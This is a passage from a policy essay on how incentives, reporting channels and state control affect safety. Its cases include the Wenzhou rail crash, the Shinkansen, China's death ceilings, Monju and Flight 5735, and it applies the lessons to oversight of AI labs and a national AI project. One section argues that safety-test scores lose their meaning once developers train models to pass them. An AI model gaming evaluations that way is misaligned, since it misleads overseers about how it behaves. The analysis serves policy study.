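| $40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The official works 40 hours throughout and is neither lazy nor corrupt. Construction progress doubles while the checks disappear, so a ministry that looked only at construction would consider the bonus a great success.

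The ministry could pay the same bonus for checks, which would bring her back to 20 hours each. But if it measures checks by counting signed forms, she will mostly sign forms rather than do the checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to offer strong incentives only to the first. This supports having separate safety inspectors even in a ministry with no conflict of interest and no wish to please industry.

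The main reward for Chinese officials is promotion. *Promotion incentives in the public sector* (2015) cites earlier studies that found provincial and city officials were more likely to be promoted if their areas grew quickly.

### The signal that stayed green

In 2003 China's new railway minister, Liu Zhijun, took charge of a plan to build about 12,000 kilometers of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world had. After the 2008 financial crisis, the leadership raised the target to about 16,000 kilometers by 2020. *Boss Rail* (Osnos, 2012) reports that crews worked around the clock and that colleagues called the minister Great Leap Liu. The ministry cut a year from the schedule of the Beijing–Shanghai line so it could open for the Communist Party's 90th anniversary. Before an earlier line opened, a German expert had asked for two to three months of driver training, but the drivers got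 10 days, according to *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* (Tu and Livingston, 2011).

On the evening of July 23, 2011, lightning struck trackside signal equipment near the city of Wenzhou and blew a fuse. Engineers normally design signals to turn red when they break, but this one stayed green. A technician noticed three other faulty signals but missed this one, according to Railway Gazette.

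The dispatcher in Shanghai, who was handling at least ten trains in the storm, told the driver of train D3115 to proceed with caution. The train's automatic protection system then stopped it. The driver called Shanghai six times in five minutes without getting through. The broken equipment couldn't detect his train, so the control center's display showed an empty track, and the dispatcher sent train D301 in behind it. After more than seven minutes, the driver of D3115 got his train moving. It reached a working section of track and appeared on the display. Less than a minute later, D301 ran into it, and several cars fell from a viaduct. Forty people died and 172 were injured.

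A subsidiary of the state-owned China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation developed the signal equipment in six months, starting in June 2007. According to Han (2012), the official report found that the subsidiary hadn't organized a formal development team or tested the product comprehensively. The ministry let the company install the equipment at Wenzhou before enough tests were finished. It also went into use across the country and won first prize in the industry's technology awards.

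It had been in service at Wenzhou since September 2009, according to Beijing Review (2011). For almost two years, skipping the tests seemed to have done no harm. Anyone who had insisted on another six months of testing would have delivered the product late, with no accident to justify the delay.

The Ministry of Railways ordered the lines, ran the trains, approved the equipment and regulated its own safety. This went further than the dual mandate of Japan's economy ministry, which regulated nuclear plants but didn't operate them. The railway ministry even had its own police force and courts.

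Time pressure probably affected the night of the crash too. A ministry manager told Osnos that staff had been warned that further delays would reduce their bonuses. Wang Mengshu, deputy chief of the committee that investigated the crash, said that maintenance workers didn't know their jobs well enough and "didn't dare" to stop the train. Stopping every train near Wenzhou until the signals worked again would have prevented the collision, but it would also have caused the kind of delay that the ministry counted.

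Corruption is a competing explanation. The Party had removed Liu five months before the crash, and state media alleged that he took 4 percent of railway deals. Bribery can explain why unqualified contractors built bridges, but it explains the signal failure less well. Investigators described a company overwhelmed with orders, whose staff inspected the design carelessly and lost files. An engineer who worked on the railway told Osnos that he couldn't identify the step that went wrong because "the whole process was compressed".

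The official report blamed 54 people. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* predicted little further political damage, because Liu was already in detention and the head of the signal company had died in August. The official report discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults, but it didn't say whether similar faults existed elsewhere.

### Slower trains and a new regulator

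China's first response was poor. Trains were running on the line again within about 30 hours, before anyone had established the cause. A Japanese rail specialist told Knowledge at Wharton that no country should do this.

The later response was much better. The government ordered a two-month safety check and halted new construction. On August 10 it cut the top speed of its fastest trains from 350 to 300 kilometers per hour, and of slower ones from 250 to 200. According to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011), the ministry recalled the flawed signal equipment and modified the controls on three lines. The manufacturer also recalled 54 Beijing–Shanghai trains because of a different fault, in sensors that could stop a train unnecessarily. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) reports that by May 2012 the government had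 admitted expanding the network too quickly.

The ministry also planned to cut rail investment by 15 percent in 2012, to 400 billion yuan. Debt may have been a bigger reason than safety, since the ministry owed 2.1 trillion yuan and was having trouble borrowing more. A government with plenty of money might have slowed down less.

Soon after the crash, China Brief's *Troubled Railway Ministry Casts Doubt on Beijing's Commitment to Reform* criticized Beijing for leaving the ministry intact. In 2013 the government abolished it. A state company, the China Railway Corporation, took over running the trains, and a new National Railway Administration became the safety regulator.

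The separation is only partial. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* explains that the railway company's own safety department usually decides whether a new line is ready for passengers. A government body normally gives formal acceptance only after the line has carried passengers for about a year in trial operation. But the tests are thorough. Engineers run an instrumented train over a new line repeatedly at different speeds. Once the line is open, a train without passengers checks it every morning, and crews have four hours every night for maintenance.

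Pay has also changed, at least in the construction company that the World Bank describes. A project manager there can earn a bonus of up to 150 percent of basic salary, based on safety and quality as well as punctuality and finances. Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend roughly this if the company can judge quality accurately. However, many project teams also keep part of the profit, which gives them a reason to save money in ways the company may not notice.

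The record since 2011 is excellent. The next widely reported fatal accident on the high-speed network came in June 2022, when a train hit landslide debris in Guizhou Province, killing the driver and injuring eight people, according to The China Project's *High-speed train accident kills one, injures eight in Guizhou Province* (2022). Passengers had made 22.9 billion high-speed trips by the end of 2024, according to China Daily's *Railway development in numbers* (2025). Even with Wenzhou included, that is about one crash death for every 560 million trips.

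Deaths per passenger-kilometer give a fairer comparison with other countries. The World Bank (2014) put China's high-speed traffic in 2013 at 214 billion passenger-kilometers. Traffic has since grown, but even ten years at the 2013 level would total 2.14 trillion passenger-kilometers. The European Union had 0.09 rail passenger deaths per billion passenger-kilometers in 2019, according to the International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics*. At that rate, China would have had about 190 deaths in those ten years. The gap between that number and China's own figure is large, although the comparison somewhat favors China because the European rate covers old and slow lines and includes passengers who died in ways other than train crashes.

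China's rail safety record had looked good before the Wenzhou crash too. Seven weeks earlier, *Comparative Rail Safety* (2011), a post on the transport blog Pedestrian Observations, ranked China's railways over the previous 20 years alongside the safest in Europe. The defective signals were already in service, but the ranking was based on passenger deaths, mostly on ordinary lines, which were very little guide to the safety of equipment designed in 2007.

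Defenders of the rush can also argue that building faster saves lives. High-speed trains took passengers off China's dangerous roads, which the World Bank estimates saved 140 lives in 2015 alone. On that estimate, delaying the whole network by a year would have led to more deaths than the Wenzhou crash. This supports building railways quickly, but it is a weak argument for skipping tests, because spending another few months on one signal design would not have delayed the whole network by a year.

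### Japan's Olympic deadline

Japan's first high-speed line, the Tokaido Shinkansen between Tokyo and Osaka, also had a deadline. The state-owned Japanese National Railways started building it in 1959 and wanted to finish before the Tokyo Olympics. The line opened on October 1, 1964, nine days before the opening ceremony.

No Shinkansen passenger has died in a collision or derailment since. In 2012, Osnos counted one accidental death in 47 years, that of a passenger caught in a closing door. Since 2012, an arsonist and a man with a knife have each killed a passenger on board.

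Much of this is due to decisions engineers made before the line opened. They gave it its own track, with no road crossings and no freight or slow trains. They put signals in the driver's cab because a driver at 210 kilometers per hour has little time to read signals beside the track. An automatic system brakes the train if the driver goes too fast and stops it if the signal is lost. A blown fuse like the one that left a signal green at Wenzhou should therefore stop a Shinkansen train.

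The engineers also tested early, finishing about 30 kilometers of the route in 1962 and running trains on it for two years. They opened the line on time but ran it below full speed for the first year while the new roadbed settled. The fastest trains took four hours between Tokyo and Osaka until November 1965, when the trip was cut to the planned 3 hours and 10 minutes. This slower start is probably the most useful detail, since it let the railway meet a politically important date without treating the line as finished.

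Japan's line went over budget instead. It cost about twice the original estimate, and the railway's president and chief engineer both left in 1963 as the overruns became public. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because China's first high-speed line also went over budget, by 75 percent. The two countries also built at different scales. Japan built one 515-kilometer line in five and a half years, while China had 9,676 kilometers of high-speed line by June 2011, seven years after it began seeking foreign trains.

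Japan also raised speeds slowly, taking more than 30 years to go from 210 to 300 kilometers per hour. In 2004 the president of Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which supplied trains to China, warned that the Chinese would need eight years to master 200 kilometers per hour and another eight to reach 350. China was running trains at 350 in 2008. Kawasaki had a commercial interest in keeping China dependent on it, and China has since run trains at 350 safely. But Chinese engineers reached that speed before the ministry had learned how to check their work.

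State ownership and a Japanese habit of caution don't explain the Shinkansen's safety record. While the state railway was building the Shinkansen, two accidents on its ordinary lines, at Mikawashima in 1962 and Tsurumi in 1963, killed more than 300 people in total. The government broke up the railway in 1987 and later sold most of the successor companies to investors, and the Shinkansen's record continued under private ownership.

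At JR West, one of those private companies, pressure to be punctual contributed to a fatal crash on a line with weaker safety equipment. On April 25, 2005, a driver on a commuter line near Osaka was running more than a minute late. JR West punished late drivers with humiliating retraining. The driver took a curve with a limit of 70 kilometers per hour at about 116, and the train hit an apartment building, killing him and 106 passengers. The line had no system to brake a speeding train at that curve. JR West also cared about punctuality on the Shinkansen, but its trains there had such a system, so a frightened driver couldn't make up time by speeding.

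Automatic brakes don't help when people have to decide whether to stop. In December 2017, staff on a Shinkansen train noticed a burning smell and strange noises but let it run for about three more hours. When it stopped at Nagoya, inspectors found that a steel frame holding the wheels had cracked almost all the way through.

### Death ceilings

A government can also set targets for safety itself. In 2004 China gave every province "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths in categories such as coal mining. Exceeding a ceiling would make it harder for a province's officials to win promotion, so they now had a career incentive to improve safety as well as output.

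Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths each province reported with its ceiling. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 and expects about 100 deaths. Chance alone will move the total up or down by around 10 from year to year. If the counts are honest, totals of 101 or 102 should be about as common as 98 or 99.

In every category of accident, Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling, with many provinces reporting totals just below it and few just above. They take this as a sign of manipulation. Officials close to the limit in December may instead have worked harder to prevent accidents or shut dangerous mines until January, which could account for some of the pattern in mining. This explanation is less convincing for other kinds of accident, since an official can't prevent every fatal car crash in a province for a month.

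Fisman and Wang also found that reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials incentives to improve safety. They suggest that incentives work better when several levels of government share them. But cities report deaths to the provinces, so some of the further fall could come from cities hiding more deaths.

Underreporting cannot explain the whole fall in coal mine deaths. Officials counted 6,995 deaths in 2002 and 333 in 2018. Even if the 2002 count was complete and officials hid two of every three deaths in 2018, the true number in 2018 would be about 1,000, which is 86 percent lower than in 2002. The mines were also producing more than twice as much coal by then. Official deaths per million tons fell from about 3 in 2004 to less than 0.1 in 2018.

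The ceilings were at most part of the reason deaths fell. Deaths were already falling when the ceilings were introduced, and mine closures and better machinery also helped. Fisman and Wang's comparison of provinces is therefore better evidence than the national trend that the incentives mattered.

Private mines in the United States remain safer. They had 12 deaths in 2018, and their death rate per ton was about a fifth of China's official rate, although American companies dig more of their coal from surface mines, which are less dangerous. Private owners can set the wrong target too. In 2005 the chief executive of Massey Energy sent managers a memo telling them to ignore requests to do anything but mine coal, including building the structures that direct fresh air through a mine. In 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Federal investigators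 found that Massey had recorded hazards in its internal books but left them out of the books it showed inspectors.

### Counting adoption but not alignment

Some governments now set targets for the use of AI, such as China's goal of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. An official can count how many hospitals have installed an AI agent, but there is no agreed measure of whether the agent reliably does what the hospital intends, so the official's superiors can see only the installations. Private labs have the same problem, since they can measure users and revenue much more easily than alignment.

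A ministry could add an alignment target, such as requiring every model to pass 95 percent of a published set of safety tests. Developers would then train their models until they passed, and the score would gradually become a less reliable guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Testers could slow this down by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. But if promotions or subsidies depended on the score, everyone involved would still have a reason not to ask whether it was a good measure of safety.

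Limits on actual harm are harder to satisfy with paperwork. A government could cap the number of serious incidents per million users, much as China capped deaths. People whose careers depend on the total shouldn't count the incidents, and auditors should look for suspicious clusters just below the limit. A cap could work well for wrong diagnoses or deleted records, which happen often enough to count, but it would do nothing about catastrophes. Chinese mines killed thousands of people a year, so officials soon learned whether their measures were working. Officials would learn very little from a count of zero AI catastrophes, just as they would from a run of safe releases.

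The multitask model implies that dangers nobody can count call for weaker rewards for speed and a separate group of people who work only on safety, on fixed salaries. But weaker rewards will slow adoption, and some of what they delay will be useful or even lifesaving, as China's trains were. A separate safety group can also become too cautious, because its members will take the blame for an accident but get no credit for a good product that arrives early.

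The Shinkansen's slow first year suggests an easier compromise for systems already in use. A ministry could meet its 2027 date with an AI agent that reads patients' records and suggests changes for a doctor to make. The ministry would let the agent make changes itself only after a year of use, so that people had time to find its faults. This wouldn't help with a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it and remove the restrictions. For such a model, the tests have to come before the deadline, and the minister has to be willing to miss it.

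## Does bad news reach those who can act?

A minister willing to miss a deadline still has to learn that something is wrong. Someone has to notice the fault and report it, and a person with authority has to believe the report and act on it. Then someone has to publish what happened so that people running similar systems can check their own.

If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, news of a fault reaches people who can act on it about 59 percent of the time. If four steps work that well but one works only one time in ten, the figure falls to less than 7 percent.

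### A chip with the wrong pins

In February 2003, top officials attended the Shanghai launch of Hanxin, a Chinese digital signal processor (a chip that handles data such as sound and images in phones and cameras). China wanted to depend less on foreign chips. Hanxin's designer, Chen Jin of Shanghai Jiaotong University, was 35 and had returned from the United States only three years earlier. According to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006), he became a national hero almost overnight.

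The chip was a fake, though accounts differ on how it was faked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reports that the chip on display was a painted piece of metal, and that the university later identified Hanxin as a Motorola product. TechSpot relayed rumors that Chen had ground the tops off Motorola chips and added his own logo. The official investigation found that the chip his team gave the evaluators had 208 pins and couldn't play music or recognize fingerprints by itself. The team used a 144-pin chip for the public demonstration, so anyone who counted the pins could have noticed the switch.

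The evaluators relied on what Chen chose to show them. They could have picked a chip themselves and run their own programs on it, but the ministry, the city and the university all wanted a Chinese chip to succeed, so nobody had much reason to insist on such a test. Chen later claimed to have developed four generations of Hanxin chips.

The government did not notice the fraud for almost three years, until January 17, 2006, when one of Chen's assistants posted an account of it on a bulletin board run by the state news agency. The assistant evidently feared being blamed. The Ministry of Science and Technology launched an inquiry the same month, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). In May, less than four months after the post, the university announced that the chips were fake and fired Chen, as Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006)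 reports.

A paying customer, such as a phone maker that needs thousands of working chips, might have noticed sooner, but private buyers can be just as careless. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from investors while running most of its tests on other companies' machines. The pharmacy chain Walgreens opened Theranos centers in its stores without properly testing the device. Employees exposed that fraud too, by talking to a journalist and a federal regulator.

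### The video from Monju

The government-controlled Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) ran Monju, an experimental reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Monju used liquid sodium to carry heat, and hot sodium burns in air. The Japan Times (2000) reports that on December 8, 1995, vibration broke a thermometer inside a pipe, and about 640 kilograms of sodium leaked out and caught fire. Nobody was hurt, and no radiation escaped. PNC knew about the fault almost at once.

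PNC took about an hour to notify the authorities. Its staff filmed the damage at 2 a.m., and a copy of the video reached headquarters at 9:30 that evening, where employees watched it. Global Voices' *Japan* (2008) reports these times from a court hearing. PNC then edited the film and hid the original from reporters and the government agency investigating the leak, according to WISE, an antinuclear information service. Officials from Fukui Prefecture, where the reactor stood, entered the pipe room themselves on December 11, and PNC admitted the concealment later that month. The PNC official who had been investigating the concealment killed himself in January.

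Online Ethics Center's *Fire by Sodium Coolant Leak at Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, Monju*, a case written for engineering students, offers an explanation for the cover-up. Nearby residents kept asking PNC whether its reactors were absolutely safe, and PNC felt it had to say yes. After that, even a harmless leak looked like proof that PNC had lied. The managers who decided on the cover-up included former engineers, so they presumably understood what the film showed.

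Private ownership would not have removed this motive, since TEPCO, a private company, was hiding cracks in its reactors during the same years. But Monju weakens the claim that a government learns more about a technology by controlling the organization that runs it, because PNC deceived the agency supervising it, among others. PNC also filed a false report about a fire at another of its plants in 1997, and the government replaced it with a new corporation the next year.

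A government can do better by making it safe to report problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, first tried to collect reports of mistakes itself, but pilots didn't trust it. In 1976 the US government set up a system in which pilots send these reports to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the FAA waives the penalty for many honest mistakes if the pilot reports them within ten days.

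### Stopping the line

In many Japanese factories, bad news traveled upward quickly. When a Toyota worker pulls the cable, a team leader comes over, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the next station. Quality circles are slower. They are small groups of workers who meet regularly to find the causes of defects and suggest fixes. The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers, a private body, began promoting them in 1962.

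The state deserves some credit. American occupation officials taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers in the late 1940s because they needed reliable radio equipment, and the Japanese government introduced an official quality mark in 1949. But Toyota traces its practice to a loom that Sakichi Toyoda, the father of the carmaker's founder, designed in the 1920s to stop itself when a thread broke.

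The best evidence that management mattered more than the state comes from a General Motors factory in Fremont, California, that had been notorious for bad quality and absenteeism. Toyota and GM reopened it together in 1984. They rehired mostly the same workers and used Toyota's methods, and the plant was soon building some of GM's best cars, even though no Japanese ministry had any authority there.

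These practices bring bad news to managers but don't make managers pass it on. In 2000 an anonymous tip led Japanese transport officials to customer complaints that Mitsubishi Motors had been hiding since the 1970s. Toyota itself agreed in 2014 to pay $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had misled the public about cars that accelerated unexpectedly. The state may therefore have little to add inside a factory, but a government inspector can be very useful once managers decide to hide a fault.

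### The harvest of 1958

During the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders believed false reports and rejected true ones. Mao wanted to outproduce Britain, and his unrealistic goals led to widespread fraud and intimidation, according to the Association for Asian Studies. Officials announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, when the real figure was probably about 200 million. Small exaggerations could explain the gap. Grain figures passed through roughly five levels of government, and if each level added 13 percent, 200 million tons would become almost 370 million.

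Planners then used the false figures to decide how much grain to take. For example, a county might grow 100 tons, need 75 to feed itself, and report 180. If the state took a quarter of the reported amount, it would take 45 tons and leave the county with 55.

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) found that local officials competed to inflate yields to please Mao, and that because of the false figures the central government didn't recognize the famine or organize systematic relief until two years after it started. China was still exporting about 4 million tons of grain in 1959. It is hard to know how many deaths bad information alone caused, because officials who exaggerated harvests were probably also eager to seize grain. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared put more of the blame on a procurement system that couldn't adjust when harvests fell short.

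Some true reports did reach the top. In early 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, traveled to Hunan and concluded that the production figures were inflated. Chen Yun, another senior leader, went to Henan and decided that false reports from the communes had deceived provincial officials. Mao was concerned, but a revolt in Tibet distracted him, and no radical rethinking followed, according to *The Great Famine*. That summer Peng set out his criticisms in a private letter to Mao, who dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views. This gave every other official a reason to keep quiet, a problem that better statistics would not have solved.

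Once China's leaders accepted that there was a famine, they acted on a scale that few governments could match. They imported almost 6 million tons of grain in 1961. Over about two years, they moved some 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside to reduce demand for state grain, and they let families farm private plots again. The government's quick recall of railway signals after the Wenzhou crash showed the same ability on a smaller scale. Supporters of state direction are right that planners can order a correction quickly, but in 1961 the correction came too late for most of the victims.

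Private managers invent figures too. Enron, an American energy company, hid its losses until it collapsed in 2001, but competitors could then take over its business. When China's food system was failing in 1959, there was no second one to take over.

### What China has published about Flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, a Boeing 737-800 belonging to China Eastern, a state-owned airline, dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. The airline immediately grounded its other 737-800s, before anyone knew the cause, and returned most of them to service in April.

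China's aviation regulator was much slower to publish. It issued a preliminary report after 30 days and short statements in 2023 and 2024. These established that the crew had valid licenses and enough rest, that the weather wasn't dangerous, and that the aircraft had no known faults before takeoff. Hall (2026) reports that the regulator gave no update on the anniversaries in 2025 and 2026. International guidelines, though, call for a final report, ideally within a year, and a statement on every anniversary until that report is published.

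It has withheld the final report, the flight data and the cockpit voice recordings. It also rejected a request for information on national security grounds, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. The evidence for the rejection is a document that circulated on Chinese social media, which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had not been able to authenticate by May 2026.

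Most of what the public knows about the dive comes from the United States. Because Boeing is an American company, US investigators took part in the inquiry, and their laboratory in Washington read the flight recorders. A Chinese citizen requested the results under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the National Transportation Safety Board released them in spring 2026. Regan reports in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position while the plane was cruising. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the American analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash.

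Aviation experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the dive was deliberate and seems to have followed a struggle in the cockpit. This is the most likely explanation, but Regan also quotes the aviation consultant Tony Stanton, who warns that the data doesn't prove who moved the switches or why. The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet. The Americans recovered four voice recordings, sent them to the Chinese regulator and kept no copy.

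This secrecy fits Drexel and Kelley's claim that China forgets its disasters, but it doesn't show that flying in China is dangerous. Chinese airlines had gone more than 11 years without a fatal crash before this one. The regulator may have learned what it needed and quietly changed its rules, in which case it is mainly airlines elsewhere that miss the lessons. After a Germanwings copilot deliberately crashed a plane in the French Alps in 2015, French investigators published a final report within a year, with recommendations on pilots' mental health and medical confidentiality that any airline could use.

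The Chinese government's ownership of the airline gives it a reason to stay silent, but its wish to control sensitive news is probably a stronger one. Other countries also report accidents poorly. Willie Walsh, head of the International Air Transport Association, complained in 2026 that many accident reports are late, incomplete or hard to get, though he said compliance was improving.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

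Private AI companies also have difficulties with people who bring bad news. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

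According to the same report, the three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

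The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, but rules about information also give it a convenient way to get rid of a critic. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired two other researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, and that both had worked on safety. Whatever the company intended, a researcher still there may now hesitate to send METR an awkward result.

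But the three could still argue their case in public and can look for work at rival labs. Reporters also follow the company's internal changes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though the company denied that it had disbanded the team (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If the three had worked on a secret government project, they could have gone to prison for speaking to a reporter, and the public might never have learned their names.

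### Replacing the outsiders

A secret national AI project would lose the scrutiny of outside researchers, who find faults that the builders missed, and of reporters, who can publish what managers would rather hide. It would also lose the scrutiny of rival labs with the skill to recognize a bad result. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found.

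These outsiders matter most when the project's own channels fail. If a report of a fault has a 59 percent chance of getting through those channels, adding an equally reliable route that fails for different reasons raises the chance of success to 83 percent. A second hotline to the same director would add much less, since the director could block both.

Secrecy can also keep people inside a project from noticing danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what they were making. They stored uranium solution in ways that risked starting a chain reaction, because nobody had told them that a smaller amount of uranium is dangerous when it's in water. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos happened to notice the risk. The army let Feynman explain the physics to the workers only after he said that Los Alamos couldn't otherwise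 take responsibility for the plant's safety.

The US Navy's nuclear program is the best evidence that a secretive state project can operate safely without much outside scrutiny. The Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for three decades, put his own representatives in shipyards and laboratories and had them report problems directly to him. Much of the evidence for this record comes from the Navy itself. The record also depended on a leader who wanted to hear about faults, and on engineers who understood the physics of their reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

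A national AI project shouldn't count on finding another Rickover. Every employee would need a legal right to report a danger without going through a manager. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to let someone else present an anonymous complaint would help. The project would also need an inspector with the right to enter any laboratory, see every test result and question staff in private. NASA's experience suggests that whoever receives the reports shouldn't have the power to punish the people who send them.

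American intelligence agencies already have a version of this, but it has a well-known weakness: officials can delay a complaint before it reaches Congress. In 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and lawmakers received it about six weeks after it was filed. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

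An AI inspector should therefore be able to go to Congress without the project director's permission, and the president shouldn't be able to fire the inspector at will, though the courts might not accept such a limit. Congress should also have its own secure copy of the project's test records. The fuel-switch data from Flight 5735 became public because a second government had kept it, while China still holds the voice recordings. A second copy of the test records would give spies another target, so it should leave out the model itself.

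## Can a state force quality on the firms it supports?

An inspector with full test records can prove that a product is dangerous, but someone still has to make the company fix it. A government that supports the company seems well placed to do this, because it can threaten to withdraw its support. South Korea's government used this threat during the country's fastest growth, and Japan's government inspected goods before export. Both countries' exports improved greatly, but people who lived beside the factories often fared much worse.

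### What South Korea asked for in return

South Korean firms had to sell abroad in return for cheap credit, protection from imports and licenses to enter new industries. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, calls such arrangements "reciprocal control mechanisms" and advises other industrializing countries to set up their own. Amsden describes export targets as the government's strictest discipline and writes that virtually every large firm faced them, however good its political connections.

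Firms that performed well got licenses to expand, and a firm that entered a risky industry might also get to enter a more profitable one. The government owned the commercial banks, so it could also punish firms. If a company defied officials, its bank might ignore its loan application and the tax office might examine its returns closely.

The government also let badly run firms go bankrupt. In the 1960s the carmaker Shinjin had a larger market share than Hyundai. It failed in the 1970s because it couldn't cope with the oil shock and competition from Hyundai's new model, the Pony. The government, as its banker, transferred its holdings to Daewoo, so the factories survived but the owners lost them. Officials did much the same to the country's largest cement maker, which had tried to perfect an old technology instead of switching to a new one.

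In her essay for The American Prospect, Amsden calls the allocation of subsidies in less successful countries, from Latin America to Eastern Europe, a "free-for-all". The Hungarian economist János Kornai had studied the Eastern European version closely. State firms in socialist Hungary rarely closed, however much money they lost. Officials took much of the profit from successful firms and gave it to failing ones, so managers gained little by doing better. Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe such firms.

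A firm with a soft budget constraint has less reason to look for faults. Suppose $4 million of testing would cut the chance of a fault in a new product from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the fault would cost $100 million. In a bailout, the state covers that whole loss.

| Chance of a bailout | Firm's expected loss without tests | Cost of tests plus remaining expected loss | Cheaper choice for the firm |
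|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $6 million | Test |
| 10% | $9 million | $5.8 million | Test |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | Either |
| 90% | $1 million | $4.2 million | Don't test |

The product is equally dangerous in every row. When a bailout is 90 percent likely, the firm saves $3.2 million on average by skipping the tests, and taxpayers bear the risk.

South Korea's treatment of Shinjin suggests a way around this. A government may be unable to let a steel mill or a car plant close, and everyone may know it, but it can keep the plant open without rescuing the owners who ran it badly. If owners expect to lose the plant when it fails, they will still pay for the tests.

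The South Korean government did not always discipline the firms it supported. Amsden concedes that most of the government's friends had probably needed a bailout at least once, and that friends usually got the failed firms too. For instance, the bankrupt cement maker's plants went to a group owned by an elder of the ruling party. Drawing on detailed studies of about 35 enterprises, she argues in the government's defense that the favored firms generally performed well. That was a reasonable judgment in 1989. Ten years later Daewoo, which had taken over Shinjin's factories and several other failed businesses, collapsed with debts of at least $50 billion. Its lenders had assumed that it was too big for the government to abandon. Discipline evidently becomes harder as the firms it helped to build get larger.

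### Inspecting goods before they left

A country can export a lot of goods without exporting good ones. The World Bank's *The Role of Standards in the East Asian Miracle* recounts that before the Second World War, Japanese consumer goods had a reputation abroad for being cheap and unreliable. A foreign shopper who had bought one bad Japanese camera might avoid all Japanese cameras, so honest firms had a reason to want the government to stop their careless competitors.

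Japan had inspected raw silk for export since the 1890s, and the Export Inspection Law of 1957 covered many manufactured goods. The government listed the products, set the standards and test methods, and had inspectors check the goods before shipping. UNIDO (1974), in a paper by an official of the trade ministry's inspection institute, lists about 11 national and 30 private agencies that did the tests required by this law and Japan's other quality laws. The official thought the system had greatly improved the reputation of Japanese goods, though his position gave him a reason to judge it favorably.

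Sewing machines provide better evidence. *Quality Improvement of Japanese Sewing Machine and Export Inspection Law* (Takeuchi, 2003) compares Japanese machines with those of Singer, the American company they imitated, using export inspection results and ratings by the Consumers Union of the United States. The American ratings are useful because Consumers Union tested products for shoppers and had no stake in Japan's exports. Japanese makers overtook Singer in the number of machines produced in 1957, but took another 12 years to overtake it in quality. Japan's camera makers overtook Germany's in quantity in 1962 and in quality 14 years later.

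The government stopped requiring export inspection of sewing machines in 1974, long before cameras (1989) and watches (1991). Takeuchi attributes this to a 1949 agreement between the makers and the government on standard parts for household machines, which cut costs and made quality more even. Camera and watch makers had no such standard. Since all three industries went through inspection, inspection can't explain why one improved sooner. Common parts are a plausible reason, though a camera is also harder to make well than a sewing machine.

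South Korea passed an Export Inspection Act in 1962. A government agency inspected the goods at first, but exports grew and foreign customers complained about quality, so the government appointed 15 private inspection bodies in 1964. It had also introduced a quality mark, the KS mark, in 1963. Lee and Kim write in *From Standards Adopter to Standards Author* that a company could use the mark only after assessors had examined its factory, testing equipment and quality control. Public bodies gave marked products priority when they bought supplies, and cinemas showed a short film called *Industrial Standardization* before the main feature.

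The evidence that this improved Korean goods is weaker than Takeuchi's. Lee and Kim show that exports rose along with the number of national standards, which grew from 43 in 1962 to about 6,700 by the end of the 1970s. That could also happen if successful exporters asked for standards. The complaints suggest that inspection was needed, but complaint rates before and after 1964 would be better evidence of whether it worked.

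### Deming and the company presidents

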